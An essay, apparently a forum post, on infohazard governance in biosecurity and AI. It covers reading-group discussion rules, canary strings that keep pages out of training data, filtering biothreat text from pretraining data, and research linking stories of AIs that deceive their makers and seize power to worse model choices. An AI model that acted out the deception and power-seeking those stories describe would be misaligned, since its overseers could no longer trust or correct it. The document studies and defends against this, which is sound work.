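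The researcher who complained about deference to senior people noted in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* that the guidance does not represent a consensus among them, and some colleagues want formal rules instead. The guidance is weakest where a rule would help most, when two participants have both thought about the risks and still disagree. Bakerlee and Alexanian say they have no good general advice for that situation beyond patience and the list of safe subjects.

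A rule could at least settle who decides. For example, a group could agree that a single objection pauses discussion of a subject until the course organisers have considered it. This would sometimes block a harmless discussion, but a reading group loses little by waiting a week. Nobody could enforce a rule in private conversations, so advice may be the best option there.

### Marking pages for AI developers

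AI developers train language models on collections of public web pages, which can include forum posts. A model may learn a dangerous detail from a post that few people read, and repeat it to anyone who asks. Deleting the post does not remove it from collections that already contain it.

An author who wants people to read a page but doesn't want developers to train AI systems on it can add a canary string. This is a long random code, usually next to a request to keep the page out of training data. The code appears only on pages that authors have marked, so a developer can search for it and drop those pages.

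The code also helps to detect whether a developer has done so, which is why it is named after the canaries that warned miners of gas. If a code has 32 characters with 16 possibilities for each, a model that had never seen it would have about a one in 18 quintillion chance of completing it from the first half. A model that completes it correctly has almost certainly trained on a page containing it. Failure to complete it is weaker evidence of the opposite, because models don't memorise all their training data.

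Canary strings became a common way to protect test questions. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, has one in its files so that developers don't accidentally train on the answers. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had still been mixed into GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. A canary string works only if developers look for it and exclude the files that contain it.

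The code also fails when people copy the text without it. If ten other sites quote a marked post and only two of them include the code, a careful developer will exclude the original and those two but train on the other eight. If authors used one shared code only on dangerous pages, an attacker could search for it to find what experts were worried about. Using the same code on many harmless pages would make such a search much less useful.

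### Filtering dangerous biology out of training data

Developers can search the training data for dangerous subjects without relying on authors to mark pages. Researchers have tested this by training otherwise similar models with and without the suspect text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, using a keyword list to flag documents and another model to judge the flagged ones. The models trained on the filtered data knew far less about the subjects used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

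The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining for much longer than models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training. This matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can retrain them.

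However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found through a search tool. An attacker who finds a hazardous forum post, for example, can paste it into a conversation and ask the model to explain it. Filtering protects against people who don't know what to look for, but the post still has to be removed from the web to keep it from people who do.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same year in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then tested the resulting model on multiple-choice questions about harmful subjects. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points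 above guessing, so we can't tell from this experiment how much filtering would reduce the accuracy of a model that would otherwise answer these questions well.

*Deep Ignorance* is also limited because it studied models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the most capable models are much larger. A larger model might work out a missing fact from the ordinary biology that a filter leaves in, just as a reader can infer a redacted word from the rest of the page. However, a developer with more resources could probably build a more accurate filter.

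### Stories about misbehaving AI

Text that contains no method might still have a harmful effect on AI systems. Forums about AI risk contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive their makers and seize power. A model trained on these descriptions might learn that AIs behave this way, and act accordingly. People who take this possibility seriously call it self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. They then asked the models to choose what to do in short scenarios. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose the bad option more often, while adding documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened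 these effects but did not eliminate them.

The experiment supports a causal link because the researchers controlled what each model was trained on. It doesn't show that any particular essay does harm, because they added the artificial documents in bulk, whereas one forum post is a tiny fraction of a real training set. A model's choice in a short written scenario may also differ from what it would do with real tools over several hours.

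Even if the link is strong, deleting such discussion would be a poor response, because people need to read about how AI systems might misbehave in order to prevent it. A developer that wants to keep the discussion out of a model can filter it from its training data. The developer could also add text about AI behaving well, which produced the large improvement in the experiment. An author who is still worried can add a canary string instead of deleting the essay.
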